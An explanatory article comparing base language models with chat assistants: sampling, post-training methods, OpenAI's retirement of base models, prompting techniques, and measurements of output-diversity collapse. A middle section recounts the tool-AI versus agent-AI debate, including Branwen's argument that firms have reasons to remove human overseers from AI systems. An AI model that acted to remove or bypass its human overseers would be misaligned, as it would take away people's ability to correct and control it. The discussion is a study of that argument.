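# Where base language models stayed in use after chat assistants took over

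## Base models, chat assistants and the shift between them

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. It learns from web pages, books, code and other documents, and when a user gives it the start of a document, it writes a plausible continuation. An assistant model, also called a chat or instruction-tuned model, is a base model trained further to answer users. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistant models. From 2022 on, assistant models replaced base models in most products, but some people kept using base models, or similar ways of working, to write fiction, explore many continuations of one text, generate training data, complete code and sample varied answers. This raises the question of whether base models can still compete with assistants at open-ended work, where many different answers would be acceptable.

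### Predicting and sampling tokens

Language models read and write text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model on real documents so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This procedure rewards true or useful text only where such text is also more likely.

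To write, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and asks the model again. This is sampling. A setting called temperature changes how adventurous the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the text so far is "The keeper climbed the stairs and lit the", and suppose the model considers only three next tokens (a real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands):

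| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 66% | 50% | 42% |
| candle | 24% | 30% | 32% |
| fire | 11% | 20% | 26% |

At temperature 1, the model samples from its probabilities unchanged, and about one story in five has a fire in it. Lower temperatures make the likely words even more likely, and near zero the keeper lights the lamp every time. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, which adds variety and, with a real vocabulary, more nonsense. An early draw also affects everything after it, because once a fire is in the story, the model must continue a story about a fire.

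Researchers usually work with log probabilities, the natural logarithms of these probabilities. "Lamp" has a log probability of about −0.69 and "fire" about −1.61. The log probability of a whole passage is the sum over its tokens, so a user can compare how likely two continuations are under the model.

### What post-training adds

A base model predicts text, so it does not necessarily do what its user asks. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, a base model, replied with more requests of the same form: explain gravity to a six-year-old, explain relativity, explain the big bang. That is a reasonable guess about how a web page containing such a line would continue, since the page might be a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained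 in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model tries to guess the pattern as if the request were text on a random web page.

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant model. The recipe that became standard comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who built InstructGPT out of GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

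- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
- Reward modelling. The contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and a separate model learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
- Reinforcement learning. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

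SFT keeps the original objective of predicting the next token, but uses documents in which a request precedes a helpful answer. The other two steps, together called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), change the objective to producing text that scores well with a judge, however rare such text was in the model's training documents.

RLHF is one form of preference training. Another is direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, describes DPO's loss function as built on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two answers' scores into the chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring one. A one-point gap means a 73% chance, and a two-point gap means 88%. DPO scores an answer by how much more probable it has become since preference training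 began, so training directly makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. Preference training also tends to make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, a side effect called diversity collapse.

Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, which shows a base model several worked examples so that it continues the pattern. Ouyang and colleagues also found that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

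These figures come from people who wanted a model to carry out a task. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models, and the contractors had to write the very first ones themselves because GPT-3's users seldom submitted instructions. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also reports a clear preference for InstructGPT on prompts sent to GPT-3. Creative work was well represented, with text generation making up about 46% of the categorised prompts and brainstorming another 11%. But the contractors judged answers individually, so the preference rate cannot show whether a hundred answers to the same prompt would differ from one another. Several of the surviving uses of base models depend on that variation.

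OpenAI said post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, the initial next-token stage, and suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Early versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, but the researchers reduced the gap by mixing some ordinary next-token training back in. A base model and the assistant made from it therefore share most of their knowledge and differ mainly in behaviour.

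### Completion requests and chat requests

Developers send text to a hosted model through an API, an interface for programs. A completion request contains a single string, which the model continues from the last character. A chat request contains a list of messages, each with a role: a system message with general instructions, then alternating user and assistant turns. The provider's software joins these into one string, with special markers between the turns, and the model writes the next assistant turn. The model still predicts tokens, but the developer loses some control over the document because everything the model writes falls inside a reply.

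The type of request a model takes does not determine whether it is a base model. OpenAI sold several instruction-tuned models through its completions interface, including text-davinci-003 and later gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

### How completion models left OpenAI's API

In June 2020, OpenAI opened its first API, which offered GPT-3 through a general "text in, text out" interface (OpenAI, 2020). The model returned a completion meant to match the pattern of the prompt, and users could "program" it with a few examples. OpenAI required a review before any application went live, and it considered open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts, especially prone to misuse.

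OpenAI added instruction-tuned models to its API as a beta in January 2021 and made them the default a year later. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, describing it as a conversational sibling of InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022), and added an interface for chat requests in March 2023.

By July 2023 chat requests made up 97% of OpenAI's API usage of GPT models. OpenAI announced that month that it would retire its older completion models in January 2024 and had no plans to publicly release new models through the completions interface. It explained that structured messages often gave better results, and that separating the developer's instructions from users' text lowered the risk of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. It also wanted to make better use of its computing capacity. OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that the chat interface did not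 yet return log probabilities for the tokens it generated, and that developers needed better ways to curb the models' "chattiness".

The remaining 3% includes both base models and instruction-tuned models that developers used through completion requests, and OpenAI did not publish the split.

In August 2023, OpenAI replaced the original GPT-3 family with two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, the last it offered to the public. They soon became outdated. OpenAI's product page *davinci-002* lists a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, rates the model's intelligence as low and recommends GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for most customers. Davinci-002 cost $2.00 per million input tokens, while GPT-4o mini, a much more capable assistant model, cost $0.15.

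Access then narrowed in stages. In August 2024 OpenAI gave notice that developers could start no new fine-tuning (further training on their own examples) of the two models after 28 October. A developer who had run into the restriction asked for suggestions in a forum thread, *Davinci-002 is not available for fine-tuning or does not exist*, and got the text of the notice in reply. Microsoft lists both among the retired models on Azure, its cloud service, with the date 27 January 2025. OpenAI gave the final notice on 26 September 2025. Its *Deprecations* schedule put the two in a group of older models "with declining usage" and set their shutdown for 28 September 2026. endoflife.date, an independent site that tracks software support, records that support for both models ended on that day. People who wanted a base model after that had to turn to other suppliers or to open checkpoints, models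 whose files anyone can download and run.

### Oracles, tools and agents

What happened to base models bears on an older argument in AI safety. Before large language models existed, some writers hoped that limiting what very capable AI does could keep it safe. An oracle AI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in *Superintelligence* (2014), would only answer questions. A tool AI would work out options and display them, and a person would decide what to do.

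Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the best-known defence of tool AI in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a research group devoted to the risks of advanced AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the user free to ignore it. In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best serve some measure, and differ only in the final step, when the tool reports the action and the agent carries it out. He thought that a general AI built as a tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

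Critics doubted that the arrangement would last. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator wrote that people in the job routinely turn a question-answerer into a tool and then an agent, letting a script act with as little human input as possible once it answers reliably. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, developed the objection at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing partly on economic grounds that firms have a standing reason to remove human overseers. If an overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can never make the whole system more than twice as fast.

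Branwen also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and what to look up will learn and infer better than one that cannot. An agent can also refrain from acting and behave like a tool, so with enough training it should match the tool everywhere and do better wherever actions help. Branwen grants that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", which is consistent with how developers build assistants, training them first on prediction and then with reinforcement learning.

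Base models are an imperfect test of this dispute. They are purer predictors than Karnofsky's tool, since they don't rank actions, but they make poor oracles, as the moon-landing prompt showed. Training only on prediction also does not guarantee that a model lacks agency. Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents that appear in text. And an assistant that only answers in a chat window is not much of an agent. Still, developers make an assistant by training a base model further, usually with some reinforcement learning, so the two can be compared in a way the original debaters could only imagine. If the argument from intelligence holds here, an assistant should be able to do whatever its base model does when a user asks. A task that the base model still does better, even when the assistant is carefully prompted, would count against the argument, at least for post-training as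 developers practise it.

Low usage of base models is weak evidence about their quality, because usage also depended on what was on offer. The figures do fit the economic half of Branwen's case, since a company with paying customers for base models would have had some reason to keep selling them. But OpenAI put its newest models behind the chat interface, left its base models with a 2021 knowledge cutoff and a higher price than a better assistant, and closed them to new fine-tuning. It then cited declining usage when it withdrew them. Worries about misuse and a shortage of computing capacity also gave it reasons to favour assistants that were unrelated to how well base models write stories. OpenAI's statistics also leave out everyone who runs an open checkpoint on their own hardware. Better evidence about quality has to come from comparing base models and assistants on the same task.

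## Choosing, prompting and sampling a base model

A comparison between a base model and an assistant is fair only if someone has set up the base model properly, which means choosing a checkpoint, writing a document for it to continue and picking sampling settings. People who send a base model the request and settings they would use for an assistant usually get poor text, and they can easily blame the model instead of the setup.

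### Which base models are available

With OpenAI's completion models gone, these are some of the main open checkpoints in late 2026:

| Base model | Developer | Released | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion |
| Kimi K2 Base | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion |
| Mistral Large 3 Base | Mistral | December 2025 | 675 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 billion |
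| Trinity-Large-Base and Trinity-Large-TrueBase | Arcee AI | January 2026 | 398 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 284 billion |
| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM | December 2026 | 9 billion |

DeepSeek published its two base models alongside the assistants built from them. Mistral offers its checkpoint as a starting point for customers' own post-training. Prelude is much smaller but unusually well documented. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), the OpenEuroLLM consortium also released earlier checkpoints, training logs and the data from the main training phase.

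The newest open models often come without a base version. DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1 Flash in September with links only to the finished model and a technical report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, describes weights that had just gone through three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, plus a compressed copy. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists model weights, a report and supporting software. None of these accounts mentions a base model, although all three companies had released one for an earlier generation and may still add one. For now, the latest open assistant and the latest open base model probably differ in generation as well as training, which makes them harder to compare. Moonshot AI had the same problem earlier, in *Kimi K2 Base*, and used an older Qwen model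 for comparison because Alibaba had not released the base checkpoint of its larger, newer one.

A base model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base needs about 1.6 terabytes of memory for its parameters alone. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (here 49 billion) for each token. That makes it faster, but the machine normally has to hold all of them in memory. By contrast, the online guide *Getting Started with Base Models* shows how to run a one-billion-parameter Llama model, an 800-megabyte file, on an ordinary processor.

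Hosted access to the large models has become less reliable. The same guide sends newcomers to Hyperbolic, a cloud company, for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. But OpenRouter, which routes requests to many hosts, has shown no provider for that model in its *Meta* listing since 16 April 2026. On 12 June, Thinking Machines Lab retired DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and several Llama base models from Tinker, its service for fine-tuning and sampling from models. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* recommends replacing the DeepSeek model, which has 671 billion parameters, with a Qwen base model that has 35 billion.

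### What the label "base" covers

Some companies use "base" for any model that customers can build on. Thinking Machines, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, recommends its Inkling model as a good "base for customization", but Inkling already has built-in reasoning, so it isn't a pure next-token predictor.

Even in the stricter sense, "base" describes a stage of training and doesn't specify the training texts. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing the reasoning of base models, explains that pretraining may end with a "mid-training" stage on a smaller and usually more specialised set of texts. If a developer mixes requests and helpful answers into those texts, the model learns to predict helpful answers before any official instruction tuning begins. Instruction tuning typically counts only errors on the answer's tokens, while pretraining also counts errors on the request's tokens,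 but both train the model to predict the answer.

Arcee AI, a small American developer, released two base checkpoints from one training run, which had three phases of 10, 4 and 3 trillion tokens. TrueBase is the model after the first phase. Base is the model after all 17 trillion tokens, including the period when developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) so that training settles. Developers typically introduce instruction data in the second and third phases, according to VentureBeat. Arcee AI writes in *Trinity Large* that most base releases have some instruction data "baked in" and that TrueBase has none.

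TrueBase was still trained partly on synthetic text. Arcee's data partner, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data for the 17-trillion-token mix. The last two training phases totaled only 7 trillion tokens, so if the run used all the synthetic text, at least a trillion tokens of it went into the first phase, which produced TrueBase. VentureBeat reports that much of the data generation consisted of rewriting web pages, such as blogs and Wikipedia articles, in condensed form. A model trained on such rewrites may pick up the rewriting model's phrasing even if it has never seen an instruction.

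TrueBase also has drawbacks. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* reports a score of 78% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. DeepSeek reports 89% for V4-Flash-Base, which uses the same number of parameters per token but was trained on over 32 trillion tokens. TrueBase can take in only 8,192 tokens at once, compared with a million for DeepSeek's models. That 8,192-token limit may be acceptable for studying what pretraining teaches but not for writing a long novel.

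Model-written text can also enter training data through ordinary web pages. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares OpenAI's davinci-002 to steel made before the first atomic tests, which is free of fallout. The researchers could not rule out that newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on other models' outputs. Neither the base nor the assistant version of Llama 3.1 405B gave them usable Czech text, so it is worth testing a checkpoint in the language it will write.

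### Checking for assistant habits

One of the two tests suggested in *Getting Started with Base Models* is to ask the model for a random number and look at the probability of each answer. A model that predicts human text should spread the probability over many numbers, with more on favourites such as 7 and 42. If a single number takes most of the probability, later training has probably narrowed the model's output.

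The other test is to inspect token probabilities in an assistant-style question-and-answer exchange. A high probability for "Certainly!" or "As an AI language model" at the start of an answer is suspicious but not proof. People have pasted many chatbot transcripts onto the web since 2022, so a good predictor would assign a high probability to such phrases in a document that looks like one. A high probability is stronger evidence in a document where no chatbot belongs, such as a letter from the 1890s or a forum thread dated 2009.

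A third check is to prompt the model with the special markers that chat software puts between turns. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a small Qwen base model produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. A fluent reply would suggest that the model was trained on text containing those markers. Gibberish is weaker evidence that it saw no instruction data, since a developer can store such data as plain text without markers. Gibberish can also make a working model seem faulty, because some programs insert the markers without showing them to the user.

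A helpful tone alone is weak evidence that a base model was trained as an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes an experiment on the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers took a direction in the assistant versions' internal activity that corresponds to acting as an assistant, and pushed the base models' activity along it while the models completed self-descriptions. The base models tended to write as helpful human characters. Pretraining text contains many helpful people, and a model can imitate them without assistant training.

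### Writing a document for the model to continue

An assistant's user describes the text they want. A base model's user writes the beginning of a document in which that text would come next. Here is a request for an assistant:

```
Write a short, sceptical newspaper review of a small lighthouse
museum. Make it dry and specific, and avoid clichés.
```

A base model might continue this with further instructions, as GPT-3 did with the moon-landing request. A version for a base model could look like this:

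```
THE COASTAL GAZETTE
Weekend, 14 May 2011

SMALL MUSEUMS, HONESTLY REVIEWED
No. 23: The Lighthouse Museum, Skerry Point
by Ruth Calder

The museum owns eleven lamps, nine of which a visitor may look at.
The tenth is in the café. As for the eleventh,
```

The heading replaces the words "newspaper review", and the column's title makes scepticism likely. The date places the article before chatbots. The opening sentences matter most, because they show what "dry and specific" means and the model tends to continue at the level of the prose it is given. The prompt has no counterpart to "avoid clichés", since a newspaper would not print that instruction, but a prompt full of clichés would produce more of them. The text breaks off mid-sentence so that the model continues it. It should also end without a trailing space, because many models store a word and the space before it as one token, and an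 extra space makes the ordinary next words unlikely.

Few-shot prompts suit short, regular outputs, where a pattern conveys the task more cheaply than a setting does:

```
Town: Skerry Point
Motto: We leave a light on

Town: Harrow Mills
Motto: Ground fine since 1740

Town: Dunmarsh
Motto: Mind the tide

Town: Vell
Motto:
```

Developers also put worked examples in the prompt when they test their own base models. DeepSeek used 5 for MMLU, 8 for a set of school mathematics problems and 25 for short factual questions. But Arcee gave TrueBase none for the programming test HumanEval+, because each task supplies the opening of a function, which is already the start of a document.

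Lighter framing can be enough for simple questions. *Steering grids* put "Answer the following question. Question:" in front of each prompt and sampled 50 answers to each. The paper acknowledged that a few-shot prompt would have made a cleaner comparison with the assistant version. Without one, differences between a base model and an assistant may come partly from the prompt.

### Sampling settings

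*Getting Started with Base Models* includes a typical request to a locally hosted model, with the prompt, a limit of 150 tokens, a temperature of 0.7, and n, the number of continuations to return. It recommends two free programs: llama.cpp's server, which returns one continuation per request, and vLLM, which can return several.

A temperature of 0.7 is cautious. In the lighthouse keeper example, it would raise "lamp" from 50% to 57% and cut "fire" from 20% to 15%. The effect builds up over hundreds of tokens, so less usual stories become much rarer than they would be under the model's own probabilities.

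Temperature 1 preserves that variety but can also produce absurd tokens. Most of the tens of thousands of tokens in a real vocabulary are absurd at any given point, and their combined probability can be noticeable. If each draw had a 1% chance of picking an absurd token, a 300-token passage would contain at least one 95% of the time, and the model would then have to continue from it.

Most software therefore offers ways to cut off the unlikely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, and rescales them. With top-p at 0.8, the keeper would light the lamp 62.5% of the time, the candle 37.5% of the time, and never a fire. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. With min-p at 0.1, the cutoff here would be 5%, so all three words would remain. When the model gives one token a probability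 of 95%, the cutoff rises to 9.5%, which excludes every other token. Min-p therefore removes nonsense from predictable passages while leaving a fair amount of variety in open-ended ones.

DeepSeek recommends running its V4 models at temperature 1 and top-p 1, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. This often works for an assistant because post-training has already concentrated its probabilities. For a base model writing prose, temperature 1 with a mild cutoff, such as top-p 0.95 or min-p 0.05, is a reasonable starting point. Researchers measuring the model's own distribution need the unchanged probabilities, even though sampling from them occasionally produces absurd text.

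### Signs of trouble

Repetition is the easiest failure to spot. The model writes a sentence, writes it again with small changes and gets stuck in a loop. In real documents, such as song lyrics or server logs, text that has repeated twice often repeats a third time, so each repetition makes the next more likely. Low temperatures make this worse. Raising the temperature or deleting the first repeated line usually helps. Many programs also offer a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, but a strong penalty also suppresses tokens the text needs to reuse, such as commas and characters' names.

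A base model also often keeps writing past the point where its user wants it to stop. It learned from documents that end when the article or page ends, so after the motto for Vell it will probably invent another town, and after the museum review it may write readers' comments or a review of a different museum. To prevent this, users set a stop sequence, a string that makes the software halt as soon as it appears. "Town:" works for the mottos and "No. 24" for the column. A token limit stops the output in the remaining cases, but it may cut off a good ending.

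A base model's output can also drift gradually. A dry review turns enthusiastic, or a story moves to another city, because each sampled sentence becomes evidence of what kind of document this is. In a long text, the opening may also fall outside the model's context window, which is 8,192 tokens for TrueBase. The practical remedy is to generate a paragraph at a time and cut back to the last good sentence when the text goes wrong. Loom editors, which keep alternative continuations as a tree, make this easy.

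Invented facts are harder to catch because they look like the rest of the text. After a list of answered questions, the model is likely to give another answer, whether or not it has learned the right one. Given 25 examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base answered 55% of the factual questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, and V4-Flash-Base answered 30%. Document framing adds to the risk. Skerry Point and its museum do not exist, and opening a prompt with an invented newspaper encourages the model to make up quotations and dates too. Users who need accurate details have to put them in the document and check whatever the model adds.

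Copying affects few-shot prompts most. The model may reuse an example's motto, "We keep a light on", for Vell, or make every town a port because two of the three examples were ports. It helps to use more varied examples and to change their selection and order between requests. When a user needs hundreds of outputs, a simple program can discard any that share a long run of words with an example.

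## How assistant training narrows the range of outputs

Assistants tend to give similar answers when they receive the same open-ended request many times. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) trained a small Mistral assistant further with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model kept reusing the same name and relationship. In both sample stories in the paper, Dr. Amelia looks after her father. Raising the temperature to 1.4 helped little. One sample at that temperature still began with Dr. Amelia, then broke down into misspellings and fragments of code.

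The narrowing happens during training, and users can't simply reverse it by changing a sampling setting. The objective used in preference training is simple enough that one can calculate how much narrowing to expect.

### The arithmetic of preference training

If RLHF pursued the reward model's score alone, the language model could drift towards strange text that happens to score highly, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it stood after SFT. Training then tries to maximise:

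```
average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model
```

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become, averaged over the answers the trained model gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the best compromise, the reward of an answer minus β times that logarithm must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would improve the total. Solving for the probability gives:

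```
new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z
```

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula. The formula also holds for DPO, since DPO and RLHF have the same optimum.

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and 60% of judges prefer A. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between their rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that a judge picks A. Those odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, so the gap is about 0.41. The formula divides this gap by β, and with β at 0.1, that raises the odds to the tenth power. After training, the odds of getting A are about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time, although 40% of judges prefer B.

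Slocum and colleagues state the result slightly differently in their Proposition 3.1. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its reference probability times p to the power 1/β, where p is the share of judges who prefer it. In the example, β is 0.1, so the exponent is 10. 0.6 to the tenth power is about 0.00605 and 0.4 to the tenth power is about 0.000105, so the ratio is again about 58. Slocum and colleagues give typical values of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so the example shows the weakest effect in that range.

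| Judges preferring A | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

The first row bears on a claim in the same paper, where Slocum and colleagues suggest that preference training would settle on one of two synonyms even if people have no strong preference between them. The formula doesn't change the odds when judges are exactly indifferent, so the effect depends on a slight but consistent preference. At β = 0.01, a preference of one percentage point is enough.

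Preference training also differs from lowering the temperature, which can only favour outputs that were already likely. In the earlier lighthouse example, lower temperatures made the fire rarer than its original 20%. If 60% of judges preferred a story with a fire to one with a lamp, and 60% preferred it to one with a candle, then training with β = 0.1 would put a fire in 94% of the stories.

### When the calculation applies

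The derivation assumes that one score per answer can describe the judges' choices. This fails if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also assumes that the reward model learns the judges' preferences exactly and that training reaches the optimum. Real training runs stop before the optimum, and a network can't adjust the probability of each possible answer independently. The 98% figure is therefore a prediction of the direction and rough strength of the pressure, and a real model may end up well below it or above it.

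The reference is usually the model after SFT, so its probabilities already lack any variety that SFT removed. The formula therefore describes only the narrowing that preference training adds.

Some narrowing is useful. Slocum and colleagues point out that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. If 60% of judges choose a correct answer and the rest have misread the question, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is an improvement. Narrowing becomes a problem when the disagreement reflects taste or opinion, because the formula treats a sincere minority view the same way as a careless click.

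*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws a more reassuring conclusion from the formula. It says the penalty rules out complete collapse, because any answer with some probability under the reference model keeps some probability after training. This is correct, but the remaining probability can be so small that someone reading samples is unlikely to see the answer. In the 80% row of the table, with β at 0.1, B turns up about once in a million answers.

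Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the narrowing instead to training for expected return. They analyse reinforcement learning as a choice among finished answers and show that the training signal for each answer equals its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. For example, suppose A and B are equally good and get a reward of 1, C is bad and gets 0, and the model currently produces them 30%, 20% and 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.5, so the signal is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, for A and 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10, for B. A pulls ahead of B only because the model already produced it more often, and its lead then gives it a larger share of the next update. If all answers got the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would not change, but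 a model in training usually produces some bad answers.

In Sinha and colleagues' account, the KL penalty limits the collapse, while Slocum and colleagues attribute the collapse to the penalty's form. The two analyses can be reconciled because they describe different points in training. Slocum and colleagues calculate where training with a penalty would end, with two equally rated answers keeping their original odds relative to each other. Sinha and colleagues describe how the model changes during training, which matters most when developers stop early or leave the penalty out.

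### Variety lost at each stage

Most comparisons involve one base model and one finished assistant, so they can't show which stage of training did the narrowing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, avoided this problem by using Olmo 3, an open model family whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released a checkpoint after each stage. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each:

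- the base model
- three from the Think line, which reasons in writing before it answers. Its SFT data held about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. It began from the Think model after SFT and went through SFT again on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, before DPO and reinforcement learning.
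- six RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, reasoning, instruction following, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt. To measure variety, the researchers converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averaged the distances between pairs of vectors. For the Think models, they removed the written reasoning before comparing answers.

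| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Base variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 points | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | one stage only | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over all 15 tasks. Both full recipes kept a little over a third of the original variety but lost the rest at different stages.

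In the Think line, nearly all of the loss of variety came from SFT, which the preference formula does not cover. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this loss to the training examples. A model that accurately predicts the writing of two similar teachers will write in the same narrow range as they do. That left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct line still had more variety after SFT, and DPO reduced it by another 23 points on average, and by 44 and 53 points on two sets of news summaries.

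The explanation is plausible, but the study can't separate it from other possible causes. The Instruct line started from a model whose outputs had already narrowed, and its second round of SFT recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. The two lines also differ in their preference data and in whether they reason before answering. A cleaner test would start from the base model each time and change only the number of teachers.

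The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, even though their reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. This is useful evidence on the theory of Sinha and colleagues, because the models should have narrowed severely if maximising reward inevitably makes answers collapse. But most of them learned fairly little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they solved 50% to 61% at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One RL-Zero model trained for longer on code did improve, from 1.6% to 66.5% on the programming test HumanEval, and its samples there stayed about as varied as the base model's. Collapse may require longer training than these models had, or rewards that can distinguish one acceptable answer from another.

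Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning forces the Think model into one answer. They suppressed it by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, but variety barely changed on most tasks. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that skipping the reasoning does not recover any variety. Their results for summaries of Reddit posts are less clear. The distance between answers doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, but the quality of the summaries fell sharply, so some of the added variety may be bad summaries.

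### Removing errors and removing alternatives

A model that makes fewer mistakes will look less varied, because there are many ways to be wrong. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. If training reduced variety only by removing errors, the correct answers should have stayed as varied as before.

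The results depended heavily on the task. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the loss of diversity remained among correct answers, so the narrowing came mostly from producing fewer programs that did not work. The share was 38% on another set of programming problems and 57% to 64% on mathematics. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required format or length. These prompts leave the content fairly open, so there are many ways to comply, and post-training removed a good part of them.

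Creative writing has no correct answers to score against. The closest available substitute is to ask a judge which of two stories is better and compare that judgment with the loss of variety. The study did this using WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas. It measured variety as an effective number of modes, which would be 1 if all 16 stories were the same and 16 if they had nothing in common.

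| Checkpoint | Effective modes in 16 stories | Comparisons won against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | – |
| Think after SFT | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think after DPO | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct after DPO | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, six models | 6.7 to 7.0 | 49% to 55% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for most of the lost variety and nearly all of the gain in quality. None of the 13 checkpoints scored well on both. For someone who needs one decent story from a model of this size, the assistant is the better choice, but a set of 16 of its stories contains fewer than three different ones.

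The stories became more alike in meaning, but their wording became more varied. A score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model. A reader who samples a few assistant stories may notice the different wording and miss that the plots are similar.

The 97% figure needs some caution. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a small assistant model, and the paper treats its verdicts as supplementary because model judges are known to be unreliable on creative work. The Instruct line was also trained on GPT-4.1's writing, and a judge may favour prose that resembles its own. Such a preference can't fully explain the result, because Think was trained on output from two unrelated models and won equally often.

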